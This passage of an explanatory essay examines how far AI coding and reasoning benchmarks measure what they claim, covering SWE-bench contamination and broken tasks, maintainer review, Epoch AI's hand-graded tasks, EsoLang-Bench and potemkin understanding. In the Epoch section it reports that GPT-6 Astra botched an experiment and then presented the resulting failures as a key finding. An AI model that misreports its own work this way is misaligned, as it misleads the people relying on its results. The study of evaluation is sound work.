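The issues, fixes and discussions are public, so they can end up in training data. To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three models about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the gold patch and 15 turns to draw out whatever the other model had memorized. Another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer, and people reviewed the strongest cases that OpenAI published.

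In the clearest example, Gemini 3 Flash was given only the ID of the username task and reproduced both changed lines with their correct line numbers. It is hard to see how it could have done this without having been trained on the fix.

OpenAI's other two examples are less convincing. In one, GPT-5.2 got the ID of another Django task and part of its description, which said that the login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. OpenAI describes the answer as the exact gold patch. The new lines are indeed the same, but GPT-5.2 put them in a different place. Simplified for a site where people log in with an email address, the two versions are:

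```python
# Gold patch
if username is None:
    username = kwargs.get("email")
if username is None or password is None:
    return

# GPT-5.2's version
if username is None or password is None:
    return
if username is None:
    username = kwargs.get("email")
```

On such a site the username is always missing at first, so the function has to fetch the email address instead. The gold patch does that before checking whether anything is still missing. GPT-5.2's version stops before fetching it, so nobody could log in with an email address. Django's existing tests would presumably catch this. GPT-5.2 had labelled its answer approximate and had written it without seeing the code. It seems to have either memorized part of the fix or guessed that part from the description.

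The third example, from Claude Opus 4.5, concerns Astropy, a library for astronomers. The model quoted, word for word, a comment and four lines of code that the gold patch deletes. But those lines were part of the old code, which a model gets when it attempts the task. Quoting them shows that Opus 4.5 had seen Astropy's source code, but not that it had seen the fix.

Even an exact match doesn't prove that the model couldn't have solved the task itself. Ofqual had the same difficulty with the leaked school projects, because a pupil might have reached a published solution independently. The username fix changes one symbol in each of two lines. A programmer who knows about the quirk of `$` could write it in a minute, and Gemini probably could too. Because of contamination, a pass on this task is poor evidence of whether the model could have solved it without having seen the fix.

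The tasks with unfair tests provide better evidence that memory made a difference. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a new setting named `edit_only`, which the issue didn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned that Django had perhaps added an `edit_only` parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, which it could only have known from material about later versions. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the best score had risen in six months. However, OpenAI shows the reasoning for only one of them, and a capable model may sometimes guess a name from the project's naming conventions. OpenAI also doesn't say how many of the 500 tasks the models remembered, so we can't calculate how much contamination raised their scores.

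Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, but the two errors don't necessarily cancel out. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, 20 of which are unfair because they require a name that nobody could guess. Model A solves 70 of the 80 fair tasks and has memorized nothing, so it scores 70%. Model B solves 64 of the fair tasks but has memorized the required names for 10 of the unfair ones, so it scores 74%. On the fair tasks, A's success rate is 87.5% and B's is 80%, so the benchmark scores both models too low and ranks them in the wrong order.

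An unfair test lowers the pass rate of models that have the skill being tested. This makes a pass weaker evidence of that skill, as contamination also does.

### SWE-bench Pro

After the audit, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks and draws them from both public and private projects. In tests that used GPT-5 to probe models' memory of the tasks, models showed fewer and milder signs of memorization on SWE-bench Pro than on Verified, and none reproduced a complete gold patch.

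OpenAI withdrew that recommendation within months, in its summer 2026 post *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The post cites a top score of 80.3%, which LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* reported for Claude Fable 5 in June. Eight months earlier, the best score had been 23.3%.

This time OpenAI screened all 731 public tasks, including those that models had passed. An automatic filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then ran tests and read the surrounding code for each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgement. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agents and the researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%), so OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. The true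 share could be higher, since nobody reviewed the tasks the filter hadn't flagged.

Most of the faults were like those in SWE-bench Verified. Some tests required details that the instructions left out, and some instructions pointed towards the wrong behaviour. But other tests checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents and the researcher found it in 4.1%.

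The top score of 80.3%, or 587 of the 731 tasks, suggests that a model can often pass broken tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of the passes were on broken tasks. The engineers' count of broken tasks raises that minimum to 105. Tests that check too little can account for only about 30 of the 56, or 69 of the 105. In the remaining cases, the model must have met requirements that the instructions left out or got wrong. It may have inferred them from the surrounding code, guessed them or remembered them, but the audit doesn't show which.

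OpenAI traces the faults to where the tasks come from. Contributors and maintainers often discuss an issue at length before they agree on a fix, and much of what they agree on is missing from the original report. They write the tests to check their own fix, not every fix that would have worked. On the dimensions that Gulikers and colleagues proposed, then, the task in SWE-bench is authentic, but the social context and the criteria for judging the result are not. On a real project, a contributor who chose the wrong name for a function would get a comment from a maintainer and rename it.

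OpenAI now hopes that experienced developers will write new benchmarks specifically for testing models. These should have clearer instructions and fairer tests, but they give up some of the realism that made SWE-bench attractive, just as Hume gave up some realism with the hiring puzzles.

### What maintainers would accept

Passing the tests doesn't mean that a project's maintainers would accept the code. In a study from March 2026, four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes written by AI. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and most had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers used GitHub, as they would for any other pull request, and either accepted each change or asked for improvements. They didn't know whether a model or a person had written it.

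The researchers also included 47 gold patches, which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Standards may have risen since then, or different maintainers may disagree, as Vermont's teachers did over portfolios. The researchers therefore scaled the scores so that 68% counted as 100%, and a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

Even with this allowance, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. With failed attempts included, the models' average score was 24 percentage points lower under the maintainers' review than on the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the five, could solve half of the issues that take a person about 50 minutes, if passing the tests counted as solving them. If the maintainers had to accept the change, it could solve half of the issues that take about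 8 minutes. Both estimates are rough.

Some of the rejected changes were hard to read or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't properly fix the fault, which the tests failed to detect. Only these undetected failures weaken the score's validity as a measure of whether a model can fix faults. If the score is meant to show whether a model can do a contributor's job, readability and following conventions are also part of the construct, and a benchmark that leaves them out suffers from construct underrepresentation.

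The comparison favours the gold patches, which were finished versions that developers could have revised after reviewers commented. The models had one attempt and no information about what the project's maintainers care about. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the gold patches, since these were already part of their projects. The researchers don't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and think better instructions might fix many of the problems.

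The study also assumes that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. To check this, the researchers had maintainers review 31 failed changes, covering 27 issues, and found a good change for only one issue. That is surprisingly few given OpenAI's 82 faulty tasks, but the 31 changes weren't a random sample, and a change can be correct without being good enough to merge. If the tests reject more good changes than the researchers assumed, the gap between tests and maintainers is smaller than 24 points.

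All five models are now old, and later ones may write tidier code. The gap seemed to be widening by about 10 points a year with newer models, but the evidence for this was weak. The trend largely disappeared when the analysis included only models that were the best available at their release.

### Hand-graded work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, moved further from automatic tests by having models do its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the round that Epoch published in October. Six models each attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, building interactive data tools, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got roughly the background information a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

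Staff then graded the results against a list of things they would expect from a colleague. According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch would hand a task over to a model only if the model met every item. The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the items on average. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. An automatic test that checked only whether the experiment ran and produced a report would probably have passed this work.

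*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the results Epoch published in November for newer models. Again, none of the six models met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale (*Epoch Capabilities Index*). The index ranks models against one another, so a model can come top without its work being good enough to use.

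A combined score also doesn't show what each model is good at. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares the two leaders from October, and puts GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the whole index but three points behind on software engineering. The two models scored the same on Epoch's tasks, even though the software score might seem the better guide to the work of Epoch's staff, who don't spend their days on mathematics problems.

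That tie may be partly luck, because a model's score, like a pupil's in Shavelson and colleagues' study, may depend heavily on which tasks it gets. Suppose that the gap between two models varies from one task to the next with a standard deviation of 25 points (an invented figure). Over 11 tasks, the number in the October round, the average gap would have a standard error of

$$\frac{25}{\sqrt{11}} \approx 7.5$$

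A real difference of 10 points could then easily go unnoticed. A company choosing between two models would do best to test both on more than 11 of its own tasks.

The scores are also hard to compare over time. According to Hong and colleagues, Epoch dropped a simple chart-drawing task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Removing tasks that models have mastered keeps the test useful for tracking what they can't do, but it makes the average lower than it would be across all of Epoch's work. Meeting 65% of the list also doesn't mean a model could do 65% of the job, since the unmet items may be the hardest.

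### How benchmarks define and sample a skill

SWE-bench has had unusually thorough audits. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) looked for similar weaknesses in 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine experts recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, where its tasks came from, how it scored answers and what its developers claimed about the results.

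| What the reviewers found | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Tasks that are complete pieces of real work | Under 10% |
| At least some randomly sampled tasks | 17.1% |
| Exact matching as at least part of the scoring | 81.3% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| A comparison with human performance | 32.4% |
| Some evidence that the benchmark measures what it claims to | 53.4% |

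Even when a benchmark defines the skill or quality it measures, the meaning can be in dispute, as with harmlessness. This was true of 47.8% of the benchmarks that gave a definition. Koretz and colleagues had a similar problem with Vermont's portfolios.

The lack of statistics makes small differences in a ranking hard to interpret. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so a score of about 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points if we treat the tasks as a random sample. Two models that score 79% and 81% may therefore be equally good, even if every test is fair and neither model has seen the answers.

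Most benchmarks don't have a random sample, however. At least 27% took some or all of their tasks from data that was easily available, and 12.3% used only such data. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score doesn't show that a model can cope with awkward ones. SWE-bench has a similar limitation, because its tasks all come from 12 Python projects. A high score doesn't show how a model would do on a bank's private software in another language, or on a poorly documented project.

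Bean and colleagues recommend that authors define the skill narrowly and say what the benchmark leaves out. For SWE-bench Verified, the definition might be "fixing a described fault in a well-known Python project so that the project's own tests pass". This is much narrower than the "autonomous software engineering" that OpenAI had used the benchmark to assess, but the evidence comes closer to supporting the narrower claim.

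The counts are approximate. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it probably excludes SWE-bench Verified. Nobody tested whether benchmarks with better documentation give more accurate scores.

To limit contamination, Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some tasks secret and checking from the start whether the source material is likely to be in training data. They cite an experiment with GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. When researchers wrote new problems of the same kind, models did significantly worse on them than on the originals, probably because the originals had leaked into their training data.

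## Testing models in unfamiliar programming languages

One way to find out whether a model relies on remembered answers is to write new problems, as researchers did for school mathematics. Another is to keep the problem but change how it is presented, so that a remembered answer no longer fits. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) cites a study in which reordering the options in a multiple-choice test lowered accuracy by up to 13%. Reordering doesn't make the questions harder, so some of the models' success apparently depended on the original order.

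Changing the programming language alters a test much more than reordering the answer options does. A model may have seen thousands of Python programs that calculate a factorial, but few or none in a language that hardly anybody uses. The comparison is fair only if both versions require the same skill. Reordering the options doesn't change the skill required, but switching to a rare language may, because the model has to learn the language as well as solve the problem.

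### EsoLang-Bench

Sharma and Chopra's benchmark, which first appeared in March 2026, has 80 programming problems for models to solve in five languages designed to be strange rather than useful. The table shows how many GitHub projects are tagged with each language and the best score any model achieved.

| Language | How it works | Projects | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Ordinary language, for comparison | 684,596 | 100% |
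| Brainfuck | Eight symbols that change a row of memory cells | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks have a meaning | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | Commands on a two-dimensional grid | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | Functions applied to functions, with no variables | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | Programs that read like plays | 11 | 2.5% |

One of the easy problems is to read two whole numbers and print their sum. In Python this takes two lines:

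```python
a, b = map(int, input().split())
print(a + b)
```

In Befunge-98, five characters are enough for an input such as `5 7`:

```
&&+.@
```

Each `&` reads a number and puts it on a stack. The `+` replaces the top two numbers with their sum, `.` prints it, and `@` ends the program. A careful programmer would still check the output format, because `.` also prints a space after the number and the benchmark compares output byte for byte.

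The five models were GPT-5.4 and o4-mini from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two Chinese models, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5. Each model got the problem and a manual for the language, and a program had to pass six tests to count as a solution. In both Python and JavaScript, GPT-5.4 and Gemini solved all 80 problems, and Qwen and Kimi solved 79. The best result in a rare language was 9 out of 80 (11.2%), by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, with up to five chances to revise each program after seeing what went wrong. Every problem that any model solved in a rare language came from the easiest quarter of the benchmark.

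Giving the models three solved examples hardly helped. Sharma and Chopra report an average gain of 0.8 percentage points, but the scores in their table give an average of about 0.3. Examples may help more when a language resembles a familiar one. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, a study from 2025, tested models on other rare languages, including Pyth, a compact relative of Python. According to Sharma and Chopra, examples raised accuracy in Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8%.

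The kind of failure depended on the language. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, only 15% to 20% of GPT-5.4's first attempts failed to compile because they broke the language's rules, while 35% to 60% ran normally but printed the wrong answer. In the other three languages, 70% to 100% of first attempts never ran.

One model's first attempt at the addition problem in Brainfuck is an example of an error of logic:

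```
,>,[<+>-]<.
```

The loop in square brackets correctly adds the second memory cell to the first. But each comma reads the code of a single character rather than a whole number. Given `5 7`, the program reads the 5 and the space, adds their character codes (53 and 32) and prints the character with code 85, the letter U.

### What the low scores were evidence of

The original abstract of *EsoLang-Bench* said that good scores on ordinary coding benchmarks "increasingly reflect memorization rather than genuine reasoning". The revised abstract drops this claim and says that the benchmark measures how well problem-solving carries over to unfamiliar languages. The narrower claim is much easier to defend. A skilled programmer who had never seen Brainfuck would score zero without a manual, but that score wouldn't show that they can't reason.

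The models had a manual, so missing documentation can't explain the results. One of the researchers used the manuals to write working solutions to most of the problems, which the team takes as proof that the manuals were sufficient. But the researcher could run each program and correct it as often as needed, while the models had at most five revisions. There is no human baseline, and most programmers would presumably do badly if they had to write a long Brainfuck program without running it.

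Sharma and Chopra think the main cause is that the models saw so little of these languages in training. Their project counts fit this explanation only loosely. Befunge-98 has fewer projects than Whitespace, but the highest score was in Befunge-98 and the lowest was in Whitespace.

The zero for Whitespace may also come partly from the test itself. According to the paper, the language ignores visible characters, but the benchmark's interpreter rejected programs containing them, and models often added a line of explanation. A more lenient interpreter might not have made many of these programs work, because the spaces between the words would count as code. According to an appendix, the three solved examples were also problems from the benchmark. A model that copied them would have scored 3 out of 80, but all five models scored zero. Either the models didn't receive the examples as listed or they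 couldn't reproduce invisible text, and neither has much to do with reasoning about the problem.

### The same models with tools

The obvious next test is to let a model run its code, as a programmer would. The original project page for EsoLang-Bench reported that OpenAI's coding agent Codex reached 13.8% in Brainfuck this way. Three months later the results were very different. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave six agents the same 80 problems in four of the languages. They left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. An agent could run programs as often as it liked, keep useful code from earlier problems, and submit up to three solutions to each problem. Two of the models had also taken part in the first study:

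| Language | GPT-5.4, first study (best) | GPT-5.4 with tools | Kimi K2.5, first study (best) | Kimi K2.5 with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 6.2% | 98.8% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2% | 100% | 2.5% | 6.3% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 100% | 0% | 31.3% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 100% | 1.2% | 2.5% |

GPT-5.4 went from solving at most 9 problems in a language to solving at least 79. The tools ran code but didn't supply answers, so the earlier scores don't show that the model lacked the reasoning these problems require. The manuals may also have improved. The new Shakespeare manual warns that the line "You are 72." is invalid, although it appears in a solution that the first paper describes as verified.

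The best agents often avoided writing the rare language themselves. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-character addition program in Brainfuck by hand, but it failed. The model then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed every test. A generator like this tracks details that are easy to lose by hand. If the Brainfuck program is at memory cell 2 and needs to add 3 to cell 5, for example, the generator outputs `>>>+++`.

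When Sharma and colleagues banned such generators, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 solved Brainfuck problems to 29, and Opus 4.6 from 64 to 27. The ban also took away the agents' command line, so losing other tools may explain part of the drop. GPT-5.4 still solved far more problems than the 5 it had solved in the first study.

Whether a generator should count depends on what the test is meant to measure. If it is meant to show that a model can get an unfamiliar system to do something useful, writing a generator is an excellent solution, and much like what programmers do when they write a compiler. If it is meant to rule out memorisation, a generator weakens the test, because the model is writing in Python, where it may have seen the algorithm many times. The problems are textbook exercises such as Fibonacci numbers and prime factors, so a model can still use a memorised method in a rare language, even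 though it can't reuse a memorised program.

Another experiment gives a better idea of what the weaker agents lacked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without written advice to use a generator, but 64 with a small library of working helper code. GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 8 with the advice and to 53 with the library. Both models could apparently plan a solution once someone else had built the basic parts. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only 7 with the library.

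These models are no longer the newest. Sharma and Chopra planned to add at least 40 unpublished problems in November 2026 and retest every model, but no results seem to be public yet. Newer models have solved all 55 puzzles in TIS-100, the game with tiny processors, so near-perfect scores on the original problems would not be surprising.

### What correlations between benchmarks can show

The six agents scored between 73.0% and 79.6% on SWE-bench Verified, but their averages in the rare languages ranged from 11.3% to 99.7%. This spread helps rank the agents, but doesn't show what the ranking measures. In the published scores, the rare-language averages have a correlation of about 0.86 with Terminal-Bench 2.0, which consists of jobs at a computer's command line. The correlation is 0.71 with SWE-bench Verified and 0.42 with LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems. The test may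 therefore have more to do with using tools well than with solving algorithmic problems. But with only six agents, the approximate 95% range for the LiveCodeBench correlation is −0.6 to 0.9.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes a way to do this properly with many models and benchmarks. The latent factor model, which psychologists use for human abilities, treats each score as a mixture of a few capabilities that nobody can observe directly:

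$$x = Lf + e$$

Here $x$ is the list of one model's scores on $p$ benchmarks, and $f$ is the list of its levels on $k$ capabilities, with $k$ smaller than $p$. The table $L$ has a row for each benchmark and a column for each capability. Its entries, called loadings, measure how strongly each capability affects each score. The list $e$ contains the part of each score that the capabilities don't explain, such as the effect of confusing instructions in one benchmark.

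Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is one standard deviation above average at solving problems and one below average at learning a new notation. If a Python test has loadings of 0.8 and 0.1 on these two capabilities, the model's expected score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.7, well above average. If a Befunge-98 test has loadings of 0.3 and 0.8, its expected score is 0.3 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.5, which is below average even though the model is good at solving problems.

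Researchers need several tests of each capability to estimate the loadings. Two tests of problem-solving should both load positively on that capability (convergent evidence), and a test of a different capability should have a lower loading on it (discriminant evidence).

Kearns tried this on 4,395 openly available models and 19 tasks, ranging from logic puzzles to recognising sarcasm. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.64, so models that were good at one task tended to be good at the others too. Part of the reason is that larger models do better at nearly everything. After Kearns removed the effect of size, the average fell to 0.48. Kearns therefore proposed a model in which size influences the capabilities:

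$$f = w \log n + \varepsilon$$

where $n$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable values a model learns in training), $w$ says how much each capability grows with size, and $\varepsilon$ is the part that size doesn't explain.

In the ordinary latent factor model, a single factor accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variance. In Kearns's version, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. However, Kearns had also rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and the limit at 100%. A model with the rescaling but without size produced nearly the same split, so the rescaling probably caused it. Kearns's version predicted scores on unseen tasks slightly better than an existing method, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

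Correlations of this kind could show whether scores in rare languages go with scores on other tests of problem-solving or on tests of learning a notation, but not whether a model remembered its answers. If some developers train on more of the internet than others, their models will have seen more of every benchmark, and contamination will look like a general capability. Help from parents could have made Vermont's portfolios look more reliable in the same way. The researcher also chooses the names of the factors, and many public models are near-copies of one another, so thousands of them provide less information than thousands of independent models would.

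The existing Python scores wouldn't be much use in such an analysis, because nearly all of them are 99% or 100%, which leaves too little variation to correlate. A better study would give many models harder problems, each to be solved in Python, in a rare language and in a newly invented one, with and without tools. It would also test separately whether the models can follow single instructions in each language.

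An experiment could reveal more about why models fail than correlations can. Sharma and Chopra suggest inventing a small language and varying how much of it models see in training. If copies of a model differed only in this exposure, and those with more of it solved many more problems, unfamiliarity would be the likely cause of the failures. If all the copies kept failing even after extensive training on the language, a lack of problem-solving ability would become a more plausible explanation.

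### Problems with no known answer

Open mathematical problems avoid much of this difficulty, because a model can't remember a solution that nobody has found. Sharma and Chopra cite a study from January 2026 in which Feng and colleagues gave an agent based on Google's Gemini 700 conjectures that were still marked as open in a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The agent found existing solutions to 8 of them in the literature, and produced solutions to 5 others that appeared to be new. AI has since solved many more open problems, including some of the most famous in mathematics.

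The 8 old solutions show that a problem is sometimes listed as "open" only because the person keeping the list hasn't seen the answer. A model could have seen such a solution in training and reproduced it without anybody noticing. The new proofs are much stronger evidence. They may still use methods the model learned from published work, as human proofs do, but the model had to find a combination that worked.

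Solving an open problem is therefore strong evidence of a model's ability, while failing to solve one is only weak evidence against it. Suppose somebody is 60% confident that a model can find new proofs, and that a model with this ability would solve a particular open problem 5% of the time, while a model without it would almost never solve it. A correct new proof then raises the person's confidence to nearly 100%, but a failure lowers it only to about 59%. Open problems would be useless for grading a programming class because almost every competent student would fail.

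## Why a test that works for people may not work for models

A model's test score may not mean what the same score would mean for a student, even if the model has never seen the questions. A short programming exam covers very little of what students could get wrong, and it works only because their mistakes are fairly predictable. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model may misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would. Such a model could pass the exam without understanding the subject.

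### How a few questions can be enough

One of their examples is the haiku, a poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables. Somebody who thinks the middle line has eight will make the same mistake in every haiku they write, so a teacher can discover it with one question. People could misunderstand haikus in countless other ways, but they do so in only a few. An exam can therefore be short, as long as each common misunderstanding leads to at least one wrong answer.

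To state this formally, let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of all statements relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function $f$ that gives 1 for every statement it treats as valid and 0 for the rest. The correct interpretation is $f^*$, and $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone set $S$ is a minimal set of statements for which

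$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \ \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

A person who judges every statement in $S$ correctly must have understood the concept. $S$ is minimal if removing any statement would allow someone who hasn't understood the concept to pass.

Recursion, where a function calls itself, can serve as a programming example:

```python
def total(n):
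    if n == 0:
        return 0
    return n + total(n - 1)

def show(n):
    if n == 0:
        return
    show(n - 1)
    print(n)
```

The call `total(3)` returns 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 6. The call `show(3)` prints 1, 2, 3, because each call waits for the next one to finish before it prints its own number. Suppose that students misunderstand recursion in only three ways (invented for this example):

| What the student thinks | `total(3)` | `show(3)` |
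|---|---|---|
| Each call waits for the next, then finishes (correct) | 6 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Recursion is a loop that finishes each round before the next | 6 | 3, 2, 1 |
| The result is whatever the last call returns | 0 | 1, 2, 3 |
| The function calls itself only once | 5 | 2, 3 |

The statements "`total(3)` returns 6" and "`show(3)` prints 1, 2, 3" then form a keystone set. A student who thinks of recursion as a loop gets the question about `total` right, and one who thinks the last call decides the result gets the question about `show` right, but only a student who understands recursion gets both right. In the pass-rate calculation, a perfect keystone set reduces the pass rate among people without the skill to zero, apart from copying and lucky guesses. If students also had a fourth misunderstanding, the two questions might miss it, so the teacher needs to know which misunderstandings students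 have.

A model might learn to recognise these two functions by their shape. If it associates functions like `total` with adding up the numbers from 1 to n, and functions like `show` with counting upwards, it will answer both questions correctly. But if the teacher changes `return 0` to `return 10`, `total(3)` returns 16 and the model still answers 6. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages. The model answers everything in the keystone set correctly, but its interpretation isn't $f^*$.

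They conclude that keystone sets are valid for models if $\mathcal{F}_l$, the set of interpretations that models can have, is the same as $\mathcal{F}_h$. (Strictly, models only need to have no misunderstandings that people lack.) They accept that a model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another sample from the same source. But people usually want to know how a model will do on other tasks, and a human exam is good evidence of that only if the model's misunderstandings are like ours.

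### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, for potemkin understanding of 32 concepts: twelve literary techniques, nine concepts from game theory and eleven psychological biases. Each model first had to define each concept. The researchers treated a correct definition as the keystone, assuming that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands what it is. They graded the 224 definitions themselves and found 94.2% correct.

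The models then had to use the concepts in three ways:

- **Classifying.** The model had to say whether an example was a true instance of the concept. Some of the examples came from recent poetry competitions, and others from Reddit posts that psychologists had labelled for biases.
- **Generating.** The model had to write an instance that met extra conditions. An analogy, for instance, might have to involve friendship, use dialogue and include the word "gravity".
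- **Editing.** The model had to change an example so that it became, or stopped being, an instance of the concept.

The published failure rates cover only concepts that the model had defined correctly. They can mislead, because the rate for classifying is double the share of wrong answers. Guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions wrong, so doubling makes a rate of 1 equal to chance. The rates for generating and editing are not doubled. In this table, the figures for each subject are averages over the seven models:

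| Task | Published rate | Wrong answers, all concepts | Literary techniques | Game theory | Psychological biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | about 28% | 27% | 21% | 35% |
| Generating | 0.40 | 40% | 40% | 71% | 16% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% | 34% | 42% | 29% |

These are high failure rates for models that nearly always gave a correct definition, but some of the failures may have little to do with understanding the concept. In the game theory tasks, models had to generate payoff tables with particular properties, and software checked the results. Two of the models failed every time. A model that understands zero-sum games can still fail by repeating a number when told not to, which is construct-irrelevant variance if the aim is to measure understanding. For symmetric games, the ban on repeats even seems impossible to satisfy when it covers the whole table, because two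 players who choose the same action get the same payoff. This conflict affects only one of the nine game theory concepts, so it can't explain most of the failures.

A definition alone is a weak keystone, and Mancoridis and colleagues tried larger keystone sets. In a simulation, a model had to define the concept and classify several examples correctly before the researchers tested it on ten more. The larger sets improved the results only modestly.

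We'd expect a much larger improvement from students. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of a class understand a concept and always classify correctly, while the other 40% misunderstand it and are right half the time. About 60% of the class would get ten questions right. Among students who had already got three right, about 92% would get the next ten right, because most of those with the misunderstanding would have missed at least one of the first three. But if a model has a 72% chance of getting any question right, it will get ten in a row right about 4% of the time, however many it has already answered correctly. The modest improvement therefore suggests that the models' errors were more scattered than those a student's misconception would cause. It doesn't show whether the errors came from a strange kind of misunderstanding or from frequent slips.

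### Models that contradict themselves

A model could also have a wrong but consistent idea of a concept, like the student who thinks haikus have eight syllables in the middle line. To test for this, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models produce five true and five false examples of each concept, then asked the same model in a separate query whether each example was a true instance. If a model's idea is consistent, its answers should match how it first labeled the examples, even if the idea is wrong.

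GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 31%, where guessing would give 50%. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, did so in fewer than 2%. (The published scores are again double these figures.) In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't. The researchers say that no human would give this combination of answers, but that isn't obvious, since people also write lines that don't work and notice when they read them back.

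In another test, a model that had answered an exam question correctly wrote five related questions. It answered each one, wrote a slightly wrong version of the answer, and judged both versions. The judgements were wrong 31% of the time on average. Mancoridis and colleagues call their result a lower bound on potemkin understanding, because a model may also accept its own wrong answers, which this method doesn't detect. But it is a lower bound only if every judgement counted as wrong reflects a misunderstanding of the concept. A model might instead have written an ambiguous question or failed to introduce the error, and it could do either while understanding the concept.

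If both tests measured how badly models misunderstand concepts, models that did badly on one should tend to do badly on the other. The published scores for the nine models show the opposite tendency, with a correlation of about −0.5. For example, o3-mini contradicted itself least but misjudged about 33% of the answers in the second test, while GPT-4o misjudged 23%. With so few models, the approximate 95% range for the correlation runs from −0.9 to 0.2, so the true correlation may be zero or slightly positive.

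### Error patterns in newer models

No one seems to have published a rerun of these tests on the models of 2026. Models have improved so much since the original tests that the old failure rates are no guide to current ones. But the argument about error patterns doesn't depend on those rates, and a more recent physics study tests it more directly by comparing models with students.

*Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on multiple-choice questions about relative motion that had not yet appeared online. Each model answered all 21 questions 30 times. GPT-5.2 averaged 73%, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and Gemini 3 Flash 97%, compared with 62% for 267 first-year physics students. But the questions that were hard for the models were not always hard for the students.

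In one question, Roberto sits on a bridge while Alice passes on a boat, and a drone flies straight across the river. Students had to say whether the drone's speed is greater for Alice than for Roberto. The answer is yes, because from the boat the drone also moves sideways. If the drone flies at 3 metres per second and the boat moves at 4, Alice sees the drone move at $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$ metres per second. About 84% of the students answered correctly. GPT-5.2 was wrong all 30 times, always answering that it depends on the two speeds.

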